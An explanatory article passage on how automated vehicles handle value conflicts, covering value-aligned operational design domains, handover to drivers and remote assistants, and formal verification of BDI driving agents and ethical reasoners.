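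### Two cars at a narrowing road

Rakow and colleagues take their definition of a conflict from *Dynamic Conflict Resolution Using Justification Based Reasoning* (Damm, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019), which models each road user by its goals, beliefs and possible actions. These three parts come from the peace researcher Johan Galtung, who saw conflict as a combination of incompatible goals, inconsistent beliefs and opposing actions.

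Suppose two cars, A and B, approach a stretch of road that is too narrow for both. Each has two goals, to drive on without waiting and to avoid a collision. Call A's goals Φ_A and B's goals Φ_B. Car A can achieve Φ_A if B waits, and B can achieve Φ_B if A waits, but nothing they do will achieve all the goals of both cars, Φ_A ∪ Φ_B.

Neither car knows everything about the situation, so the model gives each one a set of possible worlds, the versions that fit its evidence. A strategy wins if it achieves the car's goals in all of them. Rakow and colleagues describe a conflict as a case where, given the agent's beliefs, no strategy clearly beats the others. Uncertainty alone doesn't create a conflict. If A's radar and laser sensor disagree about B's speed but A is in no hurry, A can wait and still achieve its goals whether B is fast or slow.

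A conflict can be *actual*, *believed* or both. If car B is about to turn into a driveway before the road narrows, both cars can keep going, and the conflict exists only in car A's beliefs. If a car passes cyclists closely and can't detect their discomfort, the conflict is actual but not believed.

Better information can remove a conflict that exists only in the cars' beliefs, so Damm and colleagues have the cars share information before either gives anything up. They exchange observations first, then their planned actions, then their goals. B might report its position, then its plan to turn off, then agree to help A through. If a conflict remains, the cars negotiate over which goals to sacrifice, using numerical weights that have to reflect ethics and law, the same kind of numbers the scoring methods need. The paper's analysis also covers only a single moment, although two approaching cars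 have less time to negotiate with every metre they travel.

This model comes from epistemic game theory, which studies how players choose when they are unsure about the situation and each other. It is not a BDI programming language. Its goals and beliefs resemble a BDI agent's, but it has no intentions or plan library. A strategy covers every history the car might come to believe, whereas a BDI plan is a recipe for one kind of event. Designers could use the model to find conflicts and then write BDI plans to handle them.

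### What the car may decide by itself

Carmakers already define an *operational design domain* (ODD), the set of road, weather, speed and other conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate. *Meaningful human control* (2021) argued that this concept is too technical and proposed a "moral" version that also covers values and social norms. Rakow and colleagues develop a similar idea into the *value-aligned operational design domain* (VODD). A VODD lists the goals that the car may sacrifice, ranked as far as the designers can rank them. It also sets entry conditions, invariants that must hold throughout, and exit conditions that specify who takes over. Each condition has a required level of confidence.

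Their example is a car on a motorway.

| Part of the VODD | Motorway example |
|---|---|
| Goals the car may trade off | Lower emissions, shorter travel time and smoother traffic, with no ranking among them |
| Entry condition | The car does not plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds |
| Invariants | It is on the motorway in normal traffic, does not plan to leave within 30 seconds, and is still heading for location Z |
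| First exit condition | It is 85% confident that the delay will exceed the driver's limit of 20%, so it asks the driver |
| Second exit condition | It is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, so it transfers control |

Suppose a 100-kilometre journey normally takes an hour. The driver's limit is then 72 minutes. The car may slow to 90 km/h to save fuel, because the journey would take about 67 minutes. Following lorries at 80 km/h all the way would take 75 minutes, so the car would have to ask the driver first. It may not trade safety for fuel, because safety isn't on the list.

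The confidence levels also involve value judgements. A car that is 80% confident it will break the driver's limit does not ask, even though a driver with a train to catch would probably want to know. A lower threshold would make the car ask sooner but also interrupt more journeys that turn out fine. A lower threshold makes sense for leaving the motorway, since a late handover at a junction is more dangerous than a late arrival.

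The VODD permits both 90 and 100 km/h, and Rakow and colleagues leave the choice between them to the car's "situational judgement", which preferences learned from the user might later refine. Designers would therefore still need a way to rank or score the options within the VODD. The example also sets a limit on delay for the driver but none for the people in the traffic behind.

### Passing a conflict on

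Rakow and colleagues outline an architecture for using VODDs but report no implementation. The car senses its surroundings, plans and acts in a loop, and its planner has a database of VODDs. When the car detects a conflict, it first checks whether the active VODD covers the goals at stake. If so, it resolves the conflict itself. If not, it may enter another VODD, such as one for city streets, or turn to an outside authority.

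A transfer consists of an explanation suited to its recipient, a deadline for the answer and a fallback manoeuvre in case no answer arrives. The car sets the deadline by estimating the last moment an answer would still be useful. It also stores unresolved and unfamiliar conflicts so that the people who write the rules can consider them later.

For example, a broken-down van blocks the lane 150 metres ahead, and the car would have to cross a solid white line to pass it. At 50 km/h, a gentle stop at 2.5 metres per second squared takes about 39 metres. The car can therefore travel another 111 metres, or 8 seconds, before it has to start braking. A BDI agent might handle this with the following plan:

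```
plan ASK_ABOUT_BLOCKED_LANE
  trigger     new belief: passing the van is outside the active VODD
  condition   the agent believes there is time to ask
  steps       1. prepare a gentle stop behind the van
              2. send the question, the reasons and the deadline
              3. wait until the agent believes that an answer has
                 arrived or that the deadline has passed
              4. adopt the goal: follow the answer, or stop
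```

The fallback gives the car more time here, because it can keep waiting for an answer after it has stopped.

### How long a driver needs

Drivers often need several seconds to take back control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on handovers, defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious steering or braking. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average of 2.72 seconds, with study means ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

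The average is a poor guide for a designer because some drivers take much longer. Drivers also need time to act after they have taken over. The studies that Liang and colleagues compare recommend giving them between 5 and 15 seconds in total. Several used 7 seconds, but one of those found that drivers still understood the situation poorly. If the request comes much earlier, drivers may take it for a false alarm.

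By this standard, 30 seconds' notice before a motorway exit is enough for most drivers. But the car might not become 70% confident that it must leave until much later, for instance if roadworks close the lanes ahead. It would then have to hand over with less than 30 seconds left.

Takeover time also measures a simpler task than settling a value conflict. A driver can take the wheel before understanding why the car asked, and must then still weigh the options. Questions are easier to answer when the driver doesn't have to take over. A driver who learns that the journey will be 25% longer can respond without touching the controls, and has several minutes to do so.

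### Cars with nobody at the wheel

Some cars have no driver to ask. ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026) reports that Amazon's Zoox received federal approval in July to charge for rides in these vehicles, subject to state and local approval. Their passengers could accept a delay but couldn't steer around a van.

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, the rules distinguish systems that need a person to take over on request from those that don't. Systems that need a person must check that the person is ready. If nobody responds, they must bring the car to a safe state by themselves, much like Rakow and colleagues'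 fallback manoeuvre.

Driverless services have staff whom a car can ask for help, and they mostly give advice. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, roughly one for every 43. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. They answer questions a car sends, and the car can reject their advice. The signal takes about 150 milliseconds each way to American centres and 250 to those abroad, but a person also has to look at the scene and answer. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, which the senator's office published with Aurora's (2026), Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the requests aren't designed for avoiding collisions.

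The other companies, except Tesla, work in broadly similar ways. At May Mobility, assistants can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes outside its pre-approved driving behaviour, which is close to a VODD's exit condition. If one of Aurora's driverless lorries gets no response, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's staff, however, can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the seven companies the office questioned would disclose how often its assistants intervene, so it is hard to judge how much the cars depend on assistants.

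Remote assistants often answer questions of fact rather than questions about which value matters more. The Waymo car's query about the school bus in Austin was a question of fact, and what the car should do once it had the answer was already set by law. In Damm and colleagues' terms, this is the first step, sharing observations. The assistant's answer was wrong, and Rakow and colleagues' transfer procedure provides for late answers but not for wrong ones.

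### When every car asks at once

Handover also depends on how many cars need help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars waited in the road.

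SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. According to a post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear a jam.

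If 1,500 cars each ask one question at once, and 70 assistants take 20 seconds over each, the last car in the queue waits about seven minutes. A deadline worked out for one car would then be useless. Stopping as a fallback fails too, because it is cautious for a single car but can close a road when hundreds do it.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". In VODD terms, it widened what the cars may decide by themselves. A designer could also add an exit condition under which cars park before they reach a busy junction if the queue is long.

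California has since allowed emergency officials to narrow the limits from outside the car. They can electronically order autonomous vehicles out of an area, and companies must answer calls from emergency workers within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies have two minutes to direct their fleets to leave, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. Rakow and colleagues similarly suggest adapting a car to new rules while it is in service by changing its VODD's entry and exit conditions.

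### Which conflicts leave time to ask

The time available depends mostly on whether the car can wait safely. The times below are for a car travelling at 50 km/h, except on the motorway.

| Conflict | Time before the car must act | Who could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A dog runs out 20 metres ahead | 1.4 seconds until the car reaches it | The car, using priorities set in advance |
| Two cars meet on a narrow road, 150 metres apart | 2.6 seconds until both must start a gentle stop | The cars themselves, or a person once they have stopped |
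| A van blocks the lane 150 metres ahead | 8 seconds, then as long as the car can stand still | A driver or remote assistant |
| A cyclist is riding slowly ahead | As long as the car can follow | A driver or passenger, although the cyclist bears the risk |
| The motorway journey will probably take 25% longer | Several minutes | The driver or a passenger |

Handover therefore helps little in the sudden dilemmas that dominate public discussion of self-driving cars. In the dog case, even an average driver would respond too late. Rakow and colleagues allow the car to pass a conflict to an "ethical module", which could be a program that ranks principles, but its designers would have to set the priorities beforehand. In Santa Monica, a Waymo car braked but struck a child in the road, a collision the NTSB is investigating. The remote assistant reportedly called the emergency services afterwards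 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Asking a person is more useful when the conflict develops slowly, provided that the person who answers also bears the consequences. A passenger can fairly decide to arrive late, but not how closely the car passes a cyclist, because the cyclist bears most of the risk.

### How often a value may lose

Inside a VODD, the car may choose shorter travel time over lower emissions. A car that always does so breaks none of the VODD's conditions, but it hardly seems to value lower emissions. Rakow and colleagues ask how often, and in what circumstances, a car may override a value before the car counts as misaligned.

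One way to think about the limits on how the car may settle a value conflict is to imagine a second agent, E, whose goals are the car's moral and social obligations. The conflict is then between the car's goals and E's. Unlike another driver, E can't block the car's path, so the car can always ignore E.

One of their examples is a slow lorry that eases off to let another overtake, although no rule requires it to. If the lorries are travelling at 80 and 82 km/h and the faster one has to gain 80 metres, the pass takes 144 seconds, with other traffic stuck behind. If the slower lorry drops to 75 km/h, the pass takes 41 seconds and delays that lorry by less than 3 seconds. A lorry that always refuses to slow down is probably misaligned, but a single refusal doesn't clearly show misalignment. The model doesn't define how often a lorry can refuse before it counts as misaligned.

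Rakow and colleagues partly address this with a *goal pattern*, a rule for how often, or under what conditions, the car must put a value first. For example, the car might have to put environmental concerns ahead of driving efficiency for more than half the journey's distance. On a 100-kilometre journey, a monitor could add up the kilometres on which the car did so and report whether the total exceeded 50.

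A pattern like this is easy to check, but a car could satisfy it while saving little fuel. It could put the environment first in slow traffic, where doing so would barely delay it, and ignore the environment on the open motorway, where slowing down would save the most fuel. Designers could measure fuel saved instead of kilometres, but they would then need to decide how much saving is enough. They would also have to choose the period to assess, since a car might fail the test on one journey and pass it over a month.

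Limits based on frequency suit some values better than others. A saving on Tuesday can offset extra emissions on Monday, because it makes little difference which journey they come from. Cyclists' comfort can't be averaged across journeys, for the same reason that it couldn't be left to a running score. Designers need to set a minimum passing distance that holds every time, and can use goal patterns for what the car does beyond it.

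## Proving that the agent decides as specified

A minimum passing distance protects cyclists only if the agent always leaves it when overtaking. Test drives can't prove that it will, because they cover only the situations the car encounters. A model checker can prove that the agent will always decide to leave this distance by trying every order in which the agent might receive beliefs. Researchers have used this method on agents that control a car's speed, choose its lane, join a convoy and enter a junction.

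### How AJPF checks a program

AJPF, the model checker for Gwendolen programs, extends Java PathFinder, which runs Java programs on a special virtual machine. Whenever a run could continue in more than one way, the machine saves its state, follows one continuation, then returns to the saved state and tries the others. The Gwendolen interpreter is a Java program, so AJPF can explore an agent's actual code in this way. An engineer doesn't have to build a separate model of the agent, which might differ from the code in the car.

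The engineer has to specify what the agent could perceive. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* recommends listing every belief and message the agent could receive from outside, then having AJPF deliver them in every combination, including physically impossible ones. The engineer therefore doesn't need to model the road. If the list is complete, the result holds whatever the sensors report. The paper's team compiled its lists by hand.

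The properties combine "always" (□) and "eventually" (◊) with five operators that refer to the agent.

| Operator | True when |
|---|---|
| B *f* | The agent believes *f* |
| G *f* | The agent has the goal *f* |
| I *f* | The agent has the goal *f* and has selected a plan for it |
| A *f* | The last action to change the environment was the agent's action *f* |
| P *f* | *f* is true in the environment that the engineer has programmed |

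For the plan to overtake a cyclist, the main property would be

□(A overtake → (B gap_sufficient ∧ B oncoming_clear))

A *safety* property rules out something bad. One example is that the agent overtakes only when it believes that it can leave the required gap and that the oncoming lane is clear. An agent that never overtakes would satisfy this property, so engineers add *liveness* properties, which require something good to happen eventually.

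### Cruise control and lane choice

The simplest car agent in the paper has the goal of driving at the speed limit. It accelerates if it believes that the gap ahead is safe and that the driver isn't using either pedal, and it brakes if it stops believing that the gap is safe. The driver can press the accelerator, but the agent responds only if it believes the gap is safe. The team proved

□(A accelerate → B safe)

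Whenever the agent accelerates, it believes it is at a safe distance from the car in front. AJPF checked this for every combination of the agent's four incoming beliefs, including the one in which the driver brakes and accelerates at once, which a faulty sensor could report.

A second agent also changes lanes. It follows the British practice of keeping left and overtaking on the right, so it has to switch between two sets of plans and drop goals that no longer apply. The team proved that the agent moves right or left only if it believes that side is safe, regardless of the order in which its beliefs arrive.

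Neither proof establishes what distance is safe, so the team relied on earlier work by Sarah Loos and colleagues. Loos's group had used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that move continuously, to show that cars obeying a particular distance rule don't collide. The AJPF proof then shows that the agent's goals and lane-changing behavior never lead it to break that rule. Neither the KeYmaera proof nor the AJPF proof covers the software that works out whether the gap is safe, and the team assumed that this software was correct.

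### What the agent believes and what is true

That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose two cars are travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and both can brake at 5 metres per second squared. The car behind can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared and takes a second to react. In the worst case, it accelerates throughout that second, covering 31 metres and reaching 32 metres per second, and then needs another 102 metres to stop. The car in front stops in 90 metres, so a safe gap is at least 43 metres. If a programmer forgets the reaction time, both cars seem to need 90 metres, and the software reports the gap as safe even when the bumpers are almost touching. The agent then accelerates, and the cars collide when the one in front brakes. The property still holds, because the agent believed the gap was safe. A dirty sensor could have the same effect.

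The team accepted this limit on purpose. To prove □¬bad, that nothing bad ever happens, engineers would have to model the road and everyone on it, and others would struggle to see the assumptions in that model. The team instead proves properties like □B¬bad, that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. The team considers it crucial to show that the agent never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The team also wants to know whether the agent would decide as a human operator would with the same information.

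That is a reasonable test of a decision-maker, but it isn't enough for a car. People with very poor eyesight can't get a driving licence, however good their judgement. The operator P doesn't help either, because it refers to the environment the engineer programmed, not the real road.

### Three junction rules

Beliefs can also be wrong because the program itself adds them. Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021), in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, took three rules from the Highway Code: rule 170, on junctions, rule 171, on stop signs, and rule 172, on give-way signs. The team first described the car and the junction as timed automata and checked eighteen properties in UPPAAL. It then wrote a Gwendolen agent and checked twelve properties in AJPF. One of these was

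□(A enter → ((B safe_gap ∨ B new_safe_gap) ∧ B no_road_user))

The agent enters the junction only if it believes there is a safe gap and no road user in the way. All thirty properties passed. UPPAAL took at most 0.01 seconds per property, with up to three other road users, and AJPF took 6 to 10 seconds.

Rule 171 requires drivers to stop behind the line, but in the published program the agent responds to a stop sign by adding the belief "stopped" and then looking for other road users, without ordering the car to stop. Alves and colleagues explain that the agent has no driving behaviour, so they don't verify its speed or path. A property about "stopped" therefore checks only whether the program has added that belief. At a give-way sign, the agent likewise records that it has given way before it looks for other road users.

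A property can also pass without testing anything. The first in the AJPF list is

(B sign ∧ B stopped) → □G enter_by_rules_170_171

Alves and colleagues explain the formula as meaning that an agent that has stopped at a sign always adopts the goal of entering the junction under rules 170 and 171. But the formula has no "always" at the front, so it applies only to the start of the run, when the agent doesn't yet believe that it has stopped. The condition is therefore false, which makes the whole formula true whatever the agent does next. Adding the missing "always" would make the formula false, because at a give-way sign the agent also believes that it has stopped but adopts a different goal. Engineers can catch such *vacuous* properties by checking that at least one run makes the condition true.

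The two levels of checking are also only loosely connected. The UPPAAL model has clocks that have no counterpart in the Gwendolen program, and the team chose their limits because the Highway Code doesn't give any. The team matched the other parts of the model to the program in a table. If that table contains a mistake, both proofs could be sound but apply to cars that behave differently.

### Choosing the lesser harm

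Engineers can verify a choice between harms in the same way, as Dennis, Fisher and colleagues did for the aircraft that had to make an emergency landing. Fernandes and colleagues verified that when their driverless taxi can't avoid a crash, it chooses to hit an obstacle that will do little damage to the taxi or, if there is none, one that will do moderate damage. In the published scenario, the taxi has three obstacles around it, and each can do low, moderate or high damage, which gives 27 combinations. AJPF explored 25,465 states.

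That proof covers one ride and one arrangement of obstacles, and the simulation provides the taxi with the amount of damage each obstacle would do. In a real crash, the car would have to estimate the damage itself. The property also leaves out damage to the obstacle, which would be a serious omission if the obstacle were a person.

Paul Bremner and colleagues verified an ethical governor for robots in *On Proactive, Transparent, and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019). Their governor uses a simulation to predict the results of the robot's possible actions and a BDI program to judge them. As with the taxi's damage levels, a wrong prediction could lead a correct program to a bad choice.

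### Why platooning needed two tools

Joining a convoy, or platoon, involves several vehicles and depends on timing. The 2016 version of *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* describes how a car joins in front of vehicle X:

1. The car asks the leader for permission.
2. The leader tells X to drop back until there is a space of about 17 metres, then gives permission.
3. The car's human driver changes lane.
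4. The car's agent switches on automatic speed control and closes in. Once the car is within 20 metres of the vehicle ahead, the agent also switches on automatic steering.
5. The leader tells X to close up again, to about 5 metres.

The team used AJPF to prove that the agent never starts a lane change unless it believes that the leader has agreed. They also proved the liveness property that if the agent asks to join, eventually gets permission and isn't already in the correct lane, it eventually starts to change lane.

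AJPF could not prove everything the team needed. It has no clock, so it can't check how long a manoeuvre takes, and it is too slow to verify several vehicles at once. UPPAAL can do both, but it can't read Gwendolen code or reason about beliefs. The team therefore divided the problem in two.

For AJPF, the team kept the full code of one agent and simplified everything around it by removing the time limits. For example, "a reply arrives within three seconds" became "a reply eventually arrives". The simplified world allows every behaviour that the original allows, and more, so an agent that behaves correctly in the simplified world also behaves correctly in the original. For UPPAAL, the team kept the time limits and simplified the agents, leaving only the messages and commands they receive and send.

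The journal version of *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* proves that the results can be combined. Let V₁ and V₂ be two vehicles, A₁ and A₂ their agents, and C the communication between them, with a prime (′) marking a simplified version. The symbol ∥ means "running together with" and ⊨ means "satisfies". If

- V₁′ ∥ A₁ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₂′ ∥ A₂ ∥ C′ ⊨ φₐ
- V₁ ∥ A₁′ ∥ C ∥ A₂′ ∥ V₂ ⊨ φₜ

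then the full system, V₁ ∥ A₁ ∥ C ∥ A₂ ∥ V₂, satisfies both φₐ, the properties about decisions, and φₜ, the properties about timing.

This works only if each property is about either beliefs or time. The theorem doesn't cover a property about both, such as "Within half a second of a pedestrian stepping out, the agent believes that the road is blocked." The proof also assumes that the agent's reasoning takes no time. That assumption is harmless during a 20-second lane change, but less so when a dog runs out 20 metres ahead.

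The simplified agent also has to match the real one. AJPF generated 1,396 states from the agent's code, and an algorithm merged those that looked the same from outside, leaving 34. The team then built the final 29-state UPPAAL version by hand. UPPAAL took less than three seconds to check each property for a leader and three following vehicles.

Some of the published timings are inconsistent. According to the paper, making space takes 5 to 15 seconds, changing lane 15 to 25, and closing in 5 to 15. A vehicle leaves the platoon by making space and changing lane, which should take 20 to 40 seconds, but the property that the team checked gives 30 to 50. Joining involves making space, changing lane, closing in and closing the space again, which should take 30 to 70 seconds, but the property gives 50 to 90. Both ranges would be right if making space took 15 to 25 seconds, so the model probably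 used a different figure from the one in the text. As with the reversed ranks in the aircraft paper, the tool can't detect such a mismatch, so someone has to compare the model with its description.

### When there are too many states

Each additional yes-or-no belief doubles the number of combinations that AJPF has to check at a given moment. The lane-changing agent's seven incoming beliefs have 128 combinations, and the fifteen beliefs in the RoTRA query for a car approaching a red light would have 32,768. Beliefs can also change at every step, so the number of possible runs grows much faster than the number of combinations. Computer scientists call this problem *state explosion*.

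The platooning agent had too many combinations of inputs for AJPF to try them all, so the team gave it only the inputs that a real vehicle and its communications could plausibly produce. Verifying the agent took about 12 hours in the 2016 version of the paper and about 20 minutes in the journal version. The team acknowledges that this kind of proof doesn't show how the agent would respond to input nobody had anticipated.

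In an early version of the platooning work, the team modelled the environment so that every request to change lane led to a report that the car had changed lane. The agent had no plans for a failed lane change, and AJPF couldn't find the omission because no lane change ever failed in the model. The team discovered it in a driving simulator, then corrected both the model and the agent. Simulations and road tests therefore remain necessary after a proof, partly to test the model that the proof depends on.

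The platooning agent also lacks some plans it would need on a real road. The proofs assume reliable communication, on the grounds that the platoon would break up if communication failed. But the verified program has no procedure for breaking up the platoon, or for keeping it safe during a short delay. When the team added both, the number of states grew so much that AJPF couldn't verify any property.

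Other model checkers can handle far more states. In *Hybrid Verification Technique for Decision-Making of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Al-Nuaimi, Wibowo and colleagues (2021) designed a BDI agent that looks for a space in a car park. Before the car drives, they check the agent's rules with MCMAS, a model checker that represents large sets of states as compact formulas instead of visiting each state. The rules must be *consistent*, meaning that they never make the same statement both true and false, and *stable*, meaning that the agent's reasoning always settles on a conclusion. Rules would be unstable if slowing down made the agent conclude that the danger had passed, so that it sped up and saw the danger again.

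The table compares this check with several that used AJPF. The satellite, another example from *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, has to hold its position in a formation even if its thrusters break.

| Agent | Model checker | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite, any of three thrusters can break | AJPF | 16,609 | 1 hour 19 minutes |
| Satellite, only one thruster can break | AJPF | 2,890 | 7 minutes |
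| Platoon member | AJPF | 1,396 | About 20 minutes |
| Car at a junction | AJPF | 703 | 6 to 10 seconds |
| Rules for a car park | MCMAS | 1,052,670 | 0.038 seconds |

MCMAS handled more than a million states in less time than AJPF needs for a few hundred, but it checked a model of the agent's rules, whereas AJPF runs the program itself. The number of states also doesn't reliably predict how long AJPF takes. The platoon member has half as many states as the satellite with one breakable thruster, but took almost three times as long to check. According to the satellite team, some states take much longer to generate than others because the agent has to do more reasoning to reach them.

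These limits favour small agents. A designer can keep the number of combinations down by giving the agent a few broad beliefs, such as "the gap is sufficient", and leaving the details to other software. But that moves more of the car's judgement into software that AJPF doesn't check. It also makes it harder to represent values that depend on details, such as the extra room a cyclist needs on a wet road.

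### Checks while the car is driving

Engineers can also check the agent while the car is driving. A *runtime monitor* is a program that observes a running system and reports when it violates a property or an assumption. State explosion doesn't affect the monitor because it follows only the current run, but it may detect a problem too late to prevent harm.

Proofs about agents can supply assumptions for a monitor to check. In the satellite proofs, the assumptions are formulas and the results have the form "if these hold, the agent eventually believes that it is in position". One assumption is that whenever the agent switches to another fuel line, it eventually stops believing that the thruster is broken. A monitor could refute this only if the assumption set a deadline, such as ten seconds, because otherwise the agent might still drop the belief later. Similarly, the platoon leader already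 closes the space and returns to normal operation if a joining car doesn't confirm in time that it has moved into place.

Al-Nuaimi and colleagues go further and run a model checker in the car. Their agent reconsiders its actions every 100 milliseconds. Each time, it builds a model of how nearby people and vehicles might move and uses PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, to find the action most likely to succeed. In one example, a pedestrian has a 60% chance of staying on the same path, a 30% chance of moving to a safer one and a 10% chance of stopping. The team based such predictions on its own recordings in car parks and on an existing dataset of how pedestrians and drivers react to vehicles.

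This method suits a car park, where the car travels at 5 mph and moves only about 22 centimetres between checks. At 50 km/h it would move 1.4 metres, and on a busy street the agent would have to model many more people. The predictions may also be wrong. If a pedestrian moves faster than expected, the agent has to rely on a simpler rule. The car slows to 2 mph when anything comes within 6 metres of its front, or stops at once if the object is approaching fast. It always stops for anything within 3 metres.

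The other way to close the gap between belief and fact is to check the rest of the car separately. Loos and colleagues' proof does this for the cars' movement, and the platooning team relied on conventional engineering analysis of its speed and steering controllers. Perception is harder to check, especially when the software has learned from examples. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* suggests adding probabilities. Engineers could then prove, for example, that an agent whose sensors and actions are each 98% reliable will, in 97% of cases, never come to believe that it is in a bad state. That result would cover only the agent's beliefs, so to find out how often the car is actually in a bad state, engineers would also need to know how often the agent fails to notice.

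A monitor can detect some false beliefs if it has independent evidence. For example, it could compare the radar's distance measurement with an estimate from the cameras, and have the agent drop the belief "safe" if the two disagree. If the monitor uses the same faulty sensor as the agent, it will make the same mistake.

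## Checking that the specification states the right values

A model checker tests whatever property the engineer gives it. If the engineer enters a minimum passing distance of 0.5 metres instead of 1.5, AJPF can prove that the agent always leaves at least 0.5 metres. Engineers therefore separate *verification*, which checks that a system meets its specification, from *validation*, which checks that the specification is what people want. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) calls for both when a machine makes ethical choices.

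A BDI agent's values are written down, so the people affected could read and approve them. Because of a program they worked on themselves, Dennis and Fisher reject the argument that this approval would make the agent correct by construction.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

The program controls a house that can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation. It applies the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. The designers assigned a utility of −1 to having the lights on, because it uses electricity, and +10 to people being safe. They expected the house to turn on the lights and evacuate if a fire broke out at night, for a total utility of +9, but the program ruled this plan out.

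The reason lies in how the consequences are connected:

lights on (−1) → people can see → people leave the house → people are safe (+10)

The program treats one thing as a cause of another if the second would not have happened without the first. In the dark, nobody would get out without the lights, so the program counts having the lights on as a cause of people's safety. The doctrine of double effect forbids using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. A plan must meet all five of the program's conditions, and only the last depends on the total.

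| Condition | Turning on the lights and evacuating |
|---|---|
| The action itself has a utility of at least 0 | Met |
| Every intended consequence has a utility of at least 0 | Not met in the printed model |
| At least one intended consequence has a utility above 0 | Not met in the printed model |
| No bad consequence is the means to a good one | Not met |
| The total utility is above 0 | Met, at +9 |

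Raising the utility of safety to 1,000 would therefore make no difference.

Dennis and Fisher blame the fourth condition, but the model they print also seems to violate two others. It lists "lights on" as an intended consequence with a utility of −1. The only other intended consequence is that people leave the house, which has no listed utility and so presumably counts as 0. The printed model is simplified, so the full program may differ.

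A householder would probably have approved both numbers. Dennis and Fisher missed the problem because they had not fully understood the conditions, and they expect many other people would miss it too. The program's developers then couldn't agree on a remedy. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making electricity use a separate consequence of the lights being on. Electricity use would then no longer be a means to safety, since people could see just as well by lights that used no power. In the printed model, the designers would also have to list safety as an intended consequence.

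The choice of ethical theory also matters. Dennis, Bentzen and colleagues had earlier proved, in *Verifiable Machine Ethics in Changing Contexts*, that two other versions of the house always evacuate in a fire. One picks the action with the highest total utility. The other follows a rule from Kant and rejects actions that use people as a means unless those people also benefit from the goal. Stakeholders who approve a list of values therefore also need to know how the program will apply them.

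### The same mistake in a car

In an invented example, a driverless car detects a battery fire on a busy street. Its designers have assigned a utility of −1 to standing still in a traffic lane, because it delays other people, and +10 to the occupants' safety. Safety is the intended consequence of stopping.

```
stationary_in_lane  := stop                          utility  -1
people_get_out      := stationary_in_lane            utility   0
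people_safe         := people_get_out or no_fire     utility +10
```

The total is +9, and the plan to stop meets every condition except the fourth. The occupants can get out only because the car has stopped in the lane, so the bad consequence is the means to the good one. The program therefore rules out stopping, and the car keeps driving while the fire burns.

Now suppose the designers set the utility of standing still to 0 and add a separate consequence, "other traffic is delayed", at −1. The delay doesn't help anyone get out, so the program permits the stop. The total utility is still +9, and the designers care about the same things as before.

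### Two kinds of property

Dennis and Fisher propose checking two kinds of property. One is that the reasoning mechanism follows its theory, which often means that it always picks the least bad option by the theory's own standard. Their example is the robot governor that Bremner and colleagues verified. It ranks tasks by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which put protecting humans first, obeying orders second, and protecting itself third. For each law and each pair of tasks, AJPF checked the cases where the first task is better, the second is better, and the two are equal. Three tasks give 27 combinations per law. The team proved that the robot picks a task that breaks the third law only if every other task breaks the first or second.

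According to Dennis's slides for *Evaluating Machine Ethics*, the proof that the robot will settle on one of the three tasks holds only if the comparisons are transitive. If A is better than B, B better than C and C better than A, the robot may never choose.

The other kind of property is that the agent gives the agreed answer in a chosen scenario. For the house, it is

□(B fire → ◊A evacuate)

One property to check is that whenever the agent believes there is a fire, it eventually evacuates, whatever the time of day. The double-effect house applied its theory faithfully, so it could pass every check of the first kind and still fail this one. For the aircraft's emergency landing, a similar property is that the aircraft lands on the road only if the empty field is unavailable.

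Dennis has since added properties that fit neither group, such as the absence of *fanaticism*. An agent that is unsure which moral theory is right would be fanatical if it based its decisions entirely on a very unlikely theory because the stakes were enormous under that theory.

### Choosing scenarios

A failed scenario means that the values, the reasoning or the agreed answer is wrong. A pass is weaker evidence, because different specifications can give the same answers in the chosen scenarios. For instance, the two scoring formulas for overtaking a cyclist agree when the state of cyclist comfort is 9 or 2 but disagree when it is 6, so tests at 9 and 2 can't distinguish them. Testers should look for the points where the decision changes and ask people about cases on either side.

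Checking the specification also requires scenarios in which the agent should *not* act, since a house that evacuated every evening would still satisfy the fire property. On an ordinary evening with quiet children, the Kantian rule alone is as likely to lead to an evacuation as to turning on the lights, because it only vetoes actions. The researchers added a utilitarian step to choose among the actions the rule permits.

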